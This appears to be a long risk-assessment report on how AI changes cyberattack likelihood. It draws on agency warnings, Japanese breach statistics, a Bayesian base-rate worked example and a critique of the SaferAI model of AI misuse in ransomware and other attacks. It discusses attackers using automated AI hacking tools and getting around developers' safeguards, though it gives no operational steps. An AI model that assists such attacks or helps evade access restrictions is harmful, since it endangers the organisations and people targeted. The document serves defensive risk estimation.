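An estimate built from test results, attacker numbers and the state of defences can go wrong at any step, so an assessor should check it against recorded attacks. If an estimate implies that successful attacks on a sector have tripled, the sector's incident counts should show some increase. Records for 2026 suggest that attacks became more frequent, mostly from September onwards. The size of the increase is much less clear, and the best evidence comes from Japan.

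### What agencies reported during 2026

Martin reported on 22 September that software makers had fixed flaws at record rates for most of the year, but attacks did not seem to have risen to match. On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later, on 24 November, three NCSC officials wrote that they had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but they gave no counts (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were using automated tools that developers had built for authorised security tests. The effects on victims ranged from outages to attackers getting into their systems.

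US agencies also described a change without giving its size. An FBI notice from November, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), dates attacks with one of these tools, ARTEX, to at least August. The victims were in many sectors, including finance, energy and healthcare. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of wider AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.) The warning did not identify the groups responsible or the agencies they had targeted (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

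The reports from early and late November could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Software makers could be fixing three times as many flaws as a year ago while attacks have risen by only 20%. The NCSC's statement was also only about AI-assisted attacks. Suppose a country has 1,000 attacks every month, and the share that use AI rises from 5% to 20%. AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled but the total hasn't changed, so an assessor who multiplied the likelihood of attack by four would greatly overestimate it.

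Delay could also explain part of the difference, because organisations often discover a breach long after it happens. Suppose a third of breaches are discovered in the month they happen, a third the next month and a third the month after. If breaches jump from 30 a month to 90 at the start of September, the recorded number will be 50 in September, 70 in October and 90 only in November.

The agencies' statements are therefore a good reason to revisit an estimate made before September, but they don't show how much to change it.

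### The Japanese count

Companies in Japan must report a breach of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of the news site Nippon.com, reports that the Commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52.

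The Commission's own table, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), gives the exact monthly numbers:

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of breaches affecting over a million people | Reports with the number of people unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
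| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

From April to June the average was 5.6 reports a day, so the October rate was about nine times the spring rate and five times the September rate. The increase had begun before October. *Double Trouble* puts the total for the previous fiscal year at 1,256, or 3.4 a day, so the spring 2026 rate was already about two-thirds higher than the year before.

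Chance can't explain a change this large. At the spring rate, there would be about 90 reports in 16 days, and if the reports were independent, the number would rarely exceed 110. It is still unclear how many separate attacks the 830 reports describe, and how many similar attacks went unreported before.

### What else could have raised the count

One breach can produce many reports. The Commission notes that when a company hires a contractor to handle personal data, both may report the same event. On 13 November, after the Commission's count ended, attackers broke into KARTE, a marketing service run by the Japanese company Plaid, which held customer data for hundreds of other businesses. By 21 November, 108 organisations had published notices about that breach, according to *日本行銷平台 KARTE 的入侵與數百家企業的會員資料* (2026).

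Even the number of companies affected is easy to get wrong. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a report by the news agency Jiji Press, puts it at about 2,200. That figure probably comes from adding Plaid's separate counts for four kinds of data, which were 570 companies, 487, up to 409, and 754, for a sum of 2,220. *KARTE情報漏洩と退会後の個人情報* (2026), from the Japanese website ぱふぅ家のホームページ, warns against adding these counts because the same company can appear in several of them. Plaid gave no total, but at least 754 companies were affected.

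Attacks on shared services have become more common, so the average breach may now produce more reports. An MM Research Institute survey cited in the Jiji article found fewer than ten breaches a month at providers of business cloud services until the summer of 2026, and 52 in November. Those 52 made up more than a fifth of the 237 breaches the survey counted that month.

Whether an assessor should remove the duplicates depends on the question. It is better to count KARTE as one attack when judging how active attackers are, but an estimate of how likely a company is to lose customer data is better based on every company that lost data, because each was harmed. A company that stores its data with a large provider can therefore be much more likely to lose it, even if attackers never touch the company's own network.

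Public attention may also have raised the count. The Commission issued its alert about large leaks on 7 October 2026, in the middle of the 16 days. *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 12 October the ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space". Companies that hear such warnings may search their records and find breaches from months earlier. The Commission counts breaches by the date of the report, so these would all appear in October. Companies may also report minor incidents they would previously have ignored.

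The largest breaches are some evidence against attention as the main cause of the increase in reports. Reports of breaches affecting over a million people rose from 7 in three months to 22 in 16 days, about an 18-fold increase in the daily rate, and companies probably didn't overlook many breaches of that size in the spring. But 22 is a small number, and several of these reports could concern the same attack on a shared provider.

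Duplicates alone would explain the October increase over the spring rate only if they made up about 740 of the 830 reports. If half the reports were duplicates and attention had doubled the share of breaches that companies report, correcting for both would leave about 13 reports a day, still 2.3 times the spring rate. That correction is probably too large, because the spring figures also contain duplicates. A real increase of between twofold and ninefold is therefore a reasonable reading of the Japanese count.

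That range describes 16 days, but a likelihood estimate usually covers a year. If breaches ran at nine times the spring rate for three months and then returned to the spring rate, the average over the year would be three times the spring rate. An assessor who applies the ninefold figure to the whole year is assuming the surge will last.

### Comparing one count with another

Two other Japanese sources also report increases. ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026) describes a study by the credit research company Tokyo Shoko Research, which found that listed companies and their subsidiaries had disclosed a record number of data leaks and losses by the end of October. This count leaves out other companies, so it avoids some of the Commission's duplicates, but it includes data that companies simply lost. The government's National Cybersecurity Office reported a sharp rise in leaks caused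 by cyber attacks in 2026, some of a million records or more, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026).

These sources can support each other, but an assessor shouldn't join their numbers into one series. The Commission and MM Research Institute, for example, almost certainly count different things. Joining the Commission's 830 reports in half of October to the institute's 237 breaches in all of November would show breaches falling by 85% in a month.

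The Commission's count also leaves out reports from government bodies and from sectors, such as finance and telecoms, that report through other ministries. A Japanese bank could use the count as a sign that attackers are busier, but not as its own base rate. The figures are preliminary, and companies' final reports may change them.

A change in reporting rules can raise the number of recorded attacks even if the number of actual attacks stays the same. If a country required twice as many companies to report, its count could double once the rule took effect. An assessor comparing two periods should check which organisations had to report which kinds of event, and use only the part of the record where those requirements were the same in both.

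Annual series have the opposite problem of showing changes too late. Verizon's 2026 breach study covers 2025, as do the ransomware figures that showed a 50% rise in claimed attacks, so neither can show an increase that began in September 2026. Even a full-year figure for 2026 will understate it. If attacks ran at the old rate for eight months and at four times that rate for the last four, the annual total would only double.

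### Telling whether attackers used AI

*Double Trouble* says that many of the Japanese breaches are "thought" to involve AI, and the National Cybersecurity Office describes AI use only as a possibility. They are uncertain because investigators usually have to infer the use of AI from how an attack unfolded. The FBI lists rapid decisions and quick changes after failed requests as common signs, but a well-written conventional program can also be fast. The FBI also warns that attackers can alter some of the traces that identify a particular tool.

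The number of recorded attacks also depends on how easily defenders can detect them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC considers the current tools noisy and easy to detect. Some of the rise since September may therefore consist of attempts that defenders would have missed if a careful human had made them. The NCSC adds that future tools may be quieter, in which case the number of recorded AI-assisted attacks could fall while the true number grows.

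AI developers see some misuse directly, because customers run the models on the developers' computers. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone was selling AI-written ransomware, and it later described a largely automated espionage campaign. These reports are good evidence of what attackers can do with a model, but much weaker evidence of how often they do it, since a developer that improves its monitoring will find more cases even if misuse stays the same.

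Developers' reports probably also miss much of the activity in autumn 2026. The NCSC says attackers have combined the automated tools with illegally resold access or with cheap open models, which developers can't monitor. Johnson reports that Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said attackers were making effective use of older open models such as DeepSeek's. If one developer reports few cases of misuse in a year, that could mean attackers have moved to models nobody monitors.

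Whether a past attack used AI often doesn't matter for a likelihood estimate. A company that loses its customer records suffers the same harm either way, so the base rate should include every successful attack. The cause of an increase in attacks matters more for the forecast. An increase caused by cheap AI tools will probably last, because the tools will remain available and improve, whereas one caused by a single unusually active criminal group could end with an arrest.

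### Who carries out the attacks

The UK figures on critical infrastructure are the best evidence that some targets still face few capable attackers. In June 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that three-quarters of the attacks on hospitals, power, water, finance and similar services over the past year could be traced to hostile states. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports the speech, in which he named Russia, China and Iran among those states.

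According to the article's detailed account of the speech, Horne said that from January to May the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it, or 40 a month. The headline and opening sentence attribute 200 attacks to hostile states, but the detailed account doesn't establish that states were behind all the incidents. If the three-quarters share held for those months, states would account for about 150 and other attackers for about 50.

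The share also covers only incidents that reached the NCSC, and a national agency is more likely to become involved when it suspects a foreign state. Criminals may have made many more attempts that failed or that companies handled themselves. The figures are therefore a better guide to who causes serious incidents than to who attempts attacks.

A large state share does not prove that only states have the skill, either. According to Martin's account of the NCSC's annual review, even state-linked attackers often got in through flaws that already had a fix, and many criminals could have used the same flaws. States may dominate these attacks mainly because they want to spy on or disrupt power and water companies, while criminals have easier ways to make money. If so, most criminals leave infrastructure alone because they have little motive to attack it, and a cheaper tool would change the number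 of attacks less there than elsewhere.

The mix of attackers affects how far a general rise should move an estimate. Suppose criminals become five times as active and states don't change. For infrastructure with a 75% state share, the total doubles (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2). For an ordinary company with a 5% state share, it becomes 4.8 times as high. The states' share for the infrastructure would also fall from 75% to 37.5%, so a large drop in the next figure the NCSC publishes would be a sign that other attackers had become much more active. The June figure predates the autumn rise, so it can't show whether this has happened.

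Later evidence on who is attacking is mixed. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI, which fits the view that existing attackers have become busier. But the FBI said in a November notice that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave the AI very basic instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

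The FBI also cites researchers who counted more than 1,600 ARTEX installations visible on the internet in early November. This count is a poor measure of the number of attackers because one person can run several installations, some users may be legitimate testers, and it misses any installation behind a firewall. Repeating the count the same way every month would be more useful, since a steep rise would suggest that more people were adopting the tool.

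### Updating a base rate after a sudden change

Most organisations have far less data than a national regulator. Suppose an association of 200 similar companies has recorded 40 serious successful attacks in ten years, or 4 a year. The base rate for each company is then 2% a year. In the latest quarter, the association records 4 attacks, compared with the 1 expected at that rate.

The simplest update adds the new quarter to the old record:

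(40 + 4) attacks ÷ (10 + 0.25) years = 4.3 a year

The estimate rises by only 7%, even though the latest quarter ran at 16 attacks a year. This would be sensible if the true rate had been constant, because ten years of data should outweigh three months. After a sudden change, however, most of the data describe a situation that no longer exists. If the true rate had moved to 16 a year and stayed there, this average would take five years to reach 8 and ten years to reach 10, halfway between the old rate and the new one.

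A Bayesian update can allow for the possibility of a sudden change. The assessor first decides how likely it was, before seeing the new count, that the rate had changed. Then the assessor compares how well "no change" and "change" predict the count. If μ is the number of attacks expected at the old rate, k is the number recorded, and the possible new rate is m times the old one, then

strength of evidence for the change = mᵏ × e^(−(m − 1)μ)

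Here μ is 1, k is 4, and the assessor considers a fourfold increase, so the strength is 4⁴ × e^(−3), or about 12.7. Four attacks are 12.7 times as probable if the rate has quadrupled as they are if it hasn't. Suppose the assessor had put the chance of such a change at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds by 12.7 gives about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance that the rate has changed. The new estimate is then

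0.24 × 4 + 0.76 × 16 = about 13 attacks a year

For each of the 200 companies, that is a chance of about 6.4% a year instead of 2%. Other counts would have given different results:

| Attacks in the latest quarter | Simple average, per year | Chance that the rate has quadrupled | Bayesian estimate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 17% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 76% | 13.1 |
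| 6 | 4.5 | 98% | 15.8 |

The starting figure of 20% is a judgement, and the estimate depends on it. After four attacks, a starting figure of 5% would give an estimate of 8.8 a year, still more than double the old rate, and 50% would give 15.1. The starting figure should come from evidence other than the count, such as tests of AI models or attacks in other sectors. If an agency's warning was based partly on the same four attacks, using it to raise the starting figure would count them twice.

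The method is also sensitive to the problems in the Japanese figures. If all four attacks came through one breach at a shared supplier, they count as one independent event, and the chance of a fourfold change falls from 76% to 5% (assuming that the 40 earlier attacks were separate). If attention had doubled the share of attacks that companies report, the association should expect two reports in a quarter even if the number of attacks had not changed. Four reports would then be slight evidence against a fourfold rise, and the chance would fall to 14%. Spending an hour finding out how the four attacks happened and why the companies reported them may therefore improve the estimate more than using a better formula would.

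For simplicity, this example considers only "no change" and "four times as many". An assessor can add other possibilities, such as a doubling or a tenfold rise, give each a starting probability and update them in the same way. A simpler method is to count the ten old years as one year with 4 attacks. The estimate is then 8 attacks in 1.25 years, or 6.4 a year. This method reacts faster than the simple average but does not use evidence from outside the record.

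The Bayesian estimate can also fall quickly if the surge ends. If the next quarter had only one attack, the chance of a change would fall from 76% to 39%, and the estimate would fall from 13.1 to 8.7 attacks a year. If the next quarter instead had another four attacks, the chance of a change would rise to 98%.

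## A published model of how AI changes attack risk

An assessor who updates a base rate after a sudden change has to decide in advance how large a change to consider, and can't work that out from recorded attacks. One way to choose the size is to estimate how much AI alters each factor in the likelihood formula and multiply the results. The most detailed public attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI and its co-authors. It estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of attack, first without AI and then with AI at two levels of ability.

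They call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their published working is more useful than their totals because it is detailed enough to show which guesses matter most.

### Nine scenarios

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a kind of attack. Its yearly damage is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. This total covers all victims of that kind of attack worldwide, so it doesn't show the likelihood of an attack on any one organisation.

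| Attackers' level | Attack | Target | Yearly damage with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Small and medium-sized firms | Largest rise |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Small and medium-sized organisations | Rise |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Small and medium-sized firms | Rise |
| OC3 | Denial of service | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies | Rise |
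| OC3 | Ransomware | Firms with 75 to 250 employees | Rise |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies | Fall |
| OC4 | Sabotage | A regional electricity company | Rise |
| OC4 | Sabotage | A large electricity company serving several US states | Rise |
| OC5 | Espionage | A major defence contractor | Fall |

Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that were already common and dropped combinations they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. The model therefore assumes that such attackers are scarce. If AI made these attacks possible, the nine scenarios would not cover them. Adding a tenth scenario would also be difficult, because its baseline would be zero attackers, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

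### The starting point without AI

Setting a baseline takes a lot of judgement, as the scenario of ransomware against a smaller firm shows. Murray and colleagues started from about 700 ransomware affiliates worldwide and assumed that 200 were groups of about ten, the type of attacker in this scenario. Of those 200, they assumed that 40% attack firms with 75 to 250 employees, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 9 groups, which they rounded to 10, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

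The model uses 200 attempts a year for a group, a figure chosen after calculating three others: about 150 based on the group's working time, 350 based on past attacks, and 400 based on what it would take to earn a regular income. The 350 assumes three or four successful attacks per person per year, but some of the data behind it count attacks per "affiliate", which elsewhere in the model means a whole group. If the data describe whole groups, the figure should be about 35.

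The attack has nine stages that can fail, and the estimated chance of passing each one is between 50% and 90%. Multiplied together, they give a 6.4% chance of success. Each estimate assumes that the attackers have passed the stage before, so the multiplication doesn't require the stages to be independent. A successful attack costs the victim an average of $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The baseline is therefore

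10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

As a check, the authors scaled the ransom income of these ten groups up to all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims paid worldwide in 2024. This makes a huge error in the total less likely, but it can't confirm the separate factors, since 20 groups making 100 attempts each would produce the same income.

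### From benchmark scores to risk factors

To add AI, Murray and colleagues needed to link what an AI model can do in a test to what attackers achieve with it. They used two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that researchers had reported for a reward. They assigned one benchmark to each factor, for example BountyBench to the number of actors and Cybench to the cost of recovery. Some of the matches are weak. Murray and colleagues used Cybench for ransom negotiations because it includes encryption puzzles, but acknowledged that neither benchmark suits that step.

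Experts then estimated each factor, assuming attackers had AI that could solve a particular task and every easier one. With those estimates, anyone can enter a newer model's score and get a new total without consulting the experts again.

The authors calculated results for two levels of AI. "Saturated" means AI that can reliably do everything in both benchmarks. "Current" means the best scores the authors could find in October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% on BountyBench for an OpenAI coding agent.

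To convert the OpenAI agent's score into a "hardest task solved", the authors ranked 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty. The agent had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so the authors treated the agent as able to solve exactly those 14. It had solved only two of them, plus three much harder tasks. The estimates therefore describe an AI that is more reliable on easy tasks and less capable on hard ones than the real agent.

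### Nine human experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Because the process takes weeks or months, the nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against a smaller firm. For each of ten factors and five levels of AI ability, every expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop, led by people with strong forecasting records, and estimated again.

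The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of actors and the damage. On the number of actors, some argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware gang isn't technical. The LockBit gang, for instance, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work without a gang, but some replied that victims pay groups whose names they recognise. On the number of attempts, some pointed out that AI could do the slow technical work, while others doubted that groups would want the extra police attention.

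The disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of this growth is arithmetic, because a success probability of 60% can rise by two-thirds at most, while the number of people who might take up ransomware has no such limit. The disagreement still matters for anyone revising an estimate, because experts agree least about the attempt rate.

The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. One would expect an expert to give a wider range when their estimate is further from the group's average. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range was as high as 0.8 for some experts and as low as 0.08 for others. One expert estimated a factor with AI at only a third of its baseline value, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. With nine experts, one such answer can noticeably shift an average.

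### Five simulated experts

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered for all nine scenarios in the role of five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a defender of company networks. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. In eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates that account for AI come entirely from these simulated experts.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and such gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the number of actors and the number of attempts are both 70% too low, their product is 91% too low. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten, and Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated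 totals may be too low throughout.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, argue that simulated experts could make structured risk estimates cheap enough to use widely, since AI models have learned from large amounts of technical writing and can explain their reasoning. Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI study. Cheaper estimates would help because nine scenarios need thousands of them, but five experts simulated by one AI model may all make the same mistakes. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, and they sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which contradicts the study's own rules.

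### Combining the estimates

The model combines the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each round picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. After 100,000 rounds, the results show how often each level of damage occurred. Each round uses only one expert's answers so that a pessimist's high estimates aren't mixed with other experts' lower ones.

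For quantities, the authors used a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the number of groups has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40, the average is 13.5. If an expert instead gave 8, 10 and 12, the average would be 10, which is 26% lower, even though the most likely value is the same.

This partly explains the strangest result, the fall in damage from state espionage and from ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages, so neither fall is good evidence that AI made these attackers less dangerous.

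### Volume, efficacy and target uplift

Murray and colleagues divide uplift into three kinds. Two have formulas:

volume uplift = (actors × attempts per actor, with AI) ÷ (actors × attempts per actor, without AI)

efficacy uplift = success probability with AI ÷ success probability without AI

Volume uplift was largest for phishing by amateurs and for data theft with bought passwords. It was below 1 for state espionage with late-2025 AI. Efficacy rose in seven of the nine scenarios, but not in espionage or data theft.

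Target uplift means that attackers can take on larger or better-defended victims. It has no formula, so the authors compared pairs of scenarios. They found no clear sign of it in ransomware, where more groups attacked smaller firms but the number attacking large companies hardly changed. In sabotage, the number of attackers targeting the larger electricity company rose faster than the number targeting the smaller one, but successful attacks on the larger company increased less.

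The table below gives figures for ransomware against a smaller firm at each of the three levels of AI. They come from multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values, the same simple method used for the baseline. Stages that the experts did not re-estimate keep their baseline values.

| | No AI | AI of October 2025 | Benchmarks saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
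| Volume uplift | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Success probability | 6.4% | 10% | 13% |
| Efficacy uplift | 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Successful attacks a year | 128 | About 270 | About 590 |
| Yearly damage | About $100 million | About $250 million | About $550 million |

The human experts expected larger increases at both levels. The average of their simulated results was higher than three-quarters of the results, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounts for much of the expected damage.

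The simulation gives lower figures than the table because, when several uncertain factors multiply, the results tend to bunch below the product of the most likely values, with a long tail above it. Its most common total is $103 million with the AI of October 2025 and $196 million with saturated benchmarks. The $103 million is not comparable with the $102 million baseline, so their closeness does not mean that AI changed nothing. The range is a better summary than the most common total. With the AI of October 2025, it runs from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, a factor of about 200. The difference between the two levels of AI is small by comparison.

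To see which factor mattered most, the authors used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. When factors multiply, each one's share of the increase depends on the logarithm of its growth, so two factors that both double get equal credit. No single factor contributed most in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor never did in any of them. In the table above, the success probability accounts for 57% of the increase with the AI of October 2025 and 44% with saturated benchmarks, while the share from the number of groups rises from 21% to 34%. An assessor who revised only the success probability would have missed nearly half of the first increase and more than half of the second.

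Ratios can also mislead people ranking scenarios. Tripling a $1 million risk adds $2 million, while raising a $100 million risk by 10% adds $10 million. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses nearly the same product of attack volume, success probability and harm, but subtracts the total without AI from the total with it. That difference is a better basis than the ratio for deciding where to spend money.

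### Objections to multiplying separate factors

Attacks may multiply once they become profitable. In the ransomware scenario, the expected ransom per attempt rises from about $10,500 without AI to $22,000 with the AI of October 2025. Doubling the income from each attempt should attract more criminals, yet the simulated experts raised the number of groups only from 10 to 12. That might be right if joining a gang is as hard as some of the human experts believed. But the model doesn't link the number of groups to the expected ransom, so when an expert raises the success probability, the number of attackers doesn't automatically rise. Feedback can also reduce attacks, as victims improve their defences and the easiest targets run out.

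Krys, a co-author of the study, accepts that treating the factors as independent is a limitation. He explained in an online discussion that he and his co-authors could link the factors with copulas, mathematical functions that make high values of one factor tend to occur with high values of another. They had not done so because experts would then also have to estimate the strength of every link, and poor estimates might do more harm than good.

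For example, suppose AI either triples each of three factors or leaves it unchanged, with even odds. If the factors are independent, the average increase is eightfold, and the chance of the worst case, a 27-fold increase, is one in eight. If they always move together, the average is 14-fold and the chance of the worst case is one in two. The study partly avoids this problem because every factor depends on the same AI's benchmark scores and each round uses one expert's answers.

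Separate attempts can also affect one another. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports a test in which one AI model built on another model's progress, saving time and money. A fixed success probability does not account for these gains.

Bayesian networks, which represent how quantities depend on one another, can add such links. Murray and colleagues use one, but each factor in it depends mainly on the benchmarks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also proposes Bayesian networks for this purpose. It reports that the AI company Magic set its threshold for dangerous cyber ability at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks. A network that included cost could show how such a fall would affect profit and, in turn, the number of attackers.

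The study also holds defences constant. Murray and colleagues chose this because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and they say that others could extend the model. Two models from 2026 include defenders. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats a system's open flaws as a queue that grows as new flaws appear and shrinks as defenders deal with them. The average number of open flaws stayed the same when AI made both sides four times as fast, but rose substantially when only the attackers had AI.

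*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the number of attackers exploiting a flaw as growing over time. It finds that an equal speed-up for attackers and defenders can still leave defenders worse off, because it can move the defenders' bottleneck to another step. Suppose, for illustration, that a fix takes eight days to write and eight more to approve and install, and that the number of attackers doubles every eight days. That number quadruples before the fix is in place. If AI makes both the attackers and the writing of fixes four times as fast, but approval and installation still take eight days, the fix takes ten days and the number of attackers doubles every two, so it grows 32-fold.

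The SaferAI figures are therefore probably too high for an organisation whose defences are improving, and may be too low for one that approves fixes slowly.

A more basic objection is that experts might do better if asked for the total directly. They could then allow for profit, better defences and government action together, and use everything they know about an AI model instead of two benchmark scores. Experts can also agree on narrow questions without revealing that they disagree about whether the formula is right. Krys replies that the answer to a direct question depends more on each expert's own picture of the world. Experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, and with a broad one they might each have a different scenario in mind without anyone noticing.

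GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* comes closer to the direct approach. Its researchers asked experts about worms (self-spreading attack programs) in 2026, supposing that AI able to create them was widely available. With such AI, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled, and the median expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* goes further by asking forecasters for the financial loss from all cybercrime under different assumptions about AI progress.

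GovAI's two- to fivefold increase is similar to the one in the ransomware table, but neither result confirms the other, because they cover different attacks and GovAI's sample was also small. A direct estimate is better for a single overall figure when experts agree on what the question means. An organisation deciding what to fix should use separate factors, since a total doesn't show whether the danger comes from more attempts or from better ones. Using both methods would expose mistakes in either. If the factors multiply to a threefold increase but the same experts expect tenfold, they should look for what the formula leaves out.

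Neither method replaces a comparison with recorded attacks. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on damage caused by AI to test the estimates properly. They argue that numerical estimates at least make failure visible. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly records show no increase, someone can investigate why.

### What the model's age means

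The study's "current" AI was 14 months old by December 2026. At AISI's February 2026 doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown about eightfold in that time. The study's results for "current" AI were probably too low even when they came out, because the BountyBench leaderboard didn't yet include the newest models.

The saturated column is now the more relevant one, at least for the factors tied to Cybench. RAND's researchers think hacking puzzles of that kind may be close to saturation. The choice of column is less clear for the number of actors and attempts, which the model bases on BountyBench, because even GPT-6 Astra solved only 38% of Irregular's challenges on real products. Saturation is also not an upper limit on AI capability, because a benchmark can't register progress beyond a perfect score, and neither of these two measures the ability to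 take over a whole network, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy.

One assumption instead makes the model overestimate risk. Murray and colleagues suppose that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI, because in 2025 determined attackers could get around most safeguards. Developers now restrict access to their most capable cyber models, so fewer attackers can use the best AI of December 2026 than the model assumes. They suggest multiplying the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets such access. This is reasonable for closed models, but for open-weight models the chance is close to 100%.

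An assessor choosing which changes to consider in a Bayesian update could start with the number of successful attacks in the ransomware table. That number roughly doubles with the AI of October 2025 and rises between four- and fivefold with AI that saturates the benchmarks. The assessor should also consider a tenfold rise, with a lower starting probability, because the human experts expected a larger increase than the simulated ones. These figures apply to ransomware against smaller firms, so an assessor dealing with sabotage or espionage would need others.

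## How agencies, insurers and companies have revised their estimates

An assessor deciding how much to change a likelihood estimate can draw on guidance from intelligence agencies, insurers and financial supervisors, which see far more attacks than one company does. Some have revised what they tell others to expect. A revision can be a new number, a new word that stands for a range of probabilities, or a warning that old estimates no longer hold. Only a number can go straight into a likelihood formula, and it must describe the same event and period as the figure it replaces.

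### Four NCSC judgements

The NCSC's publications are the easiest to compare because the agency has written about the subject repeatedly and uses the probability yardstick in its formal judgements.

| Published | Period | Main judgements | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Two years | AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks. Advanced uses are unlikely before 2025. | Three groups, by skill |
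| May 2025 | To 2027 | AI will almost certainly increase the frequency and intensity of threats. Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely. | States, criminals and companies that sell hacking tools |
| November 2026 | To 2028 | A ransomware attack on critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware is highly likely. | China, Russia and Iran, by name |
| December 2026 | The present | It is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of UK company networks. | The models themselves |

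The first report in the series, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, graded how much AI would help each group of attackers over two years. The grades ran from "minimal" through "moderate" and "uplift" to "significant".

| Stage of an attack | Most capable states | Other capable states, organised criminals and firms that sell to states | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching victims | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
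| Deceiving people and stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Writing malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through the network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

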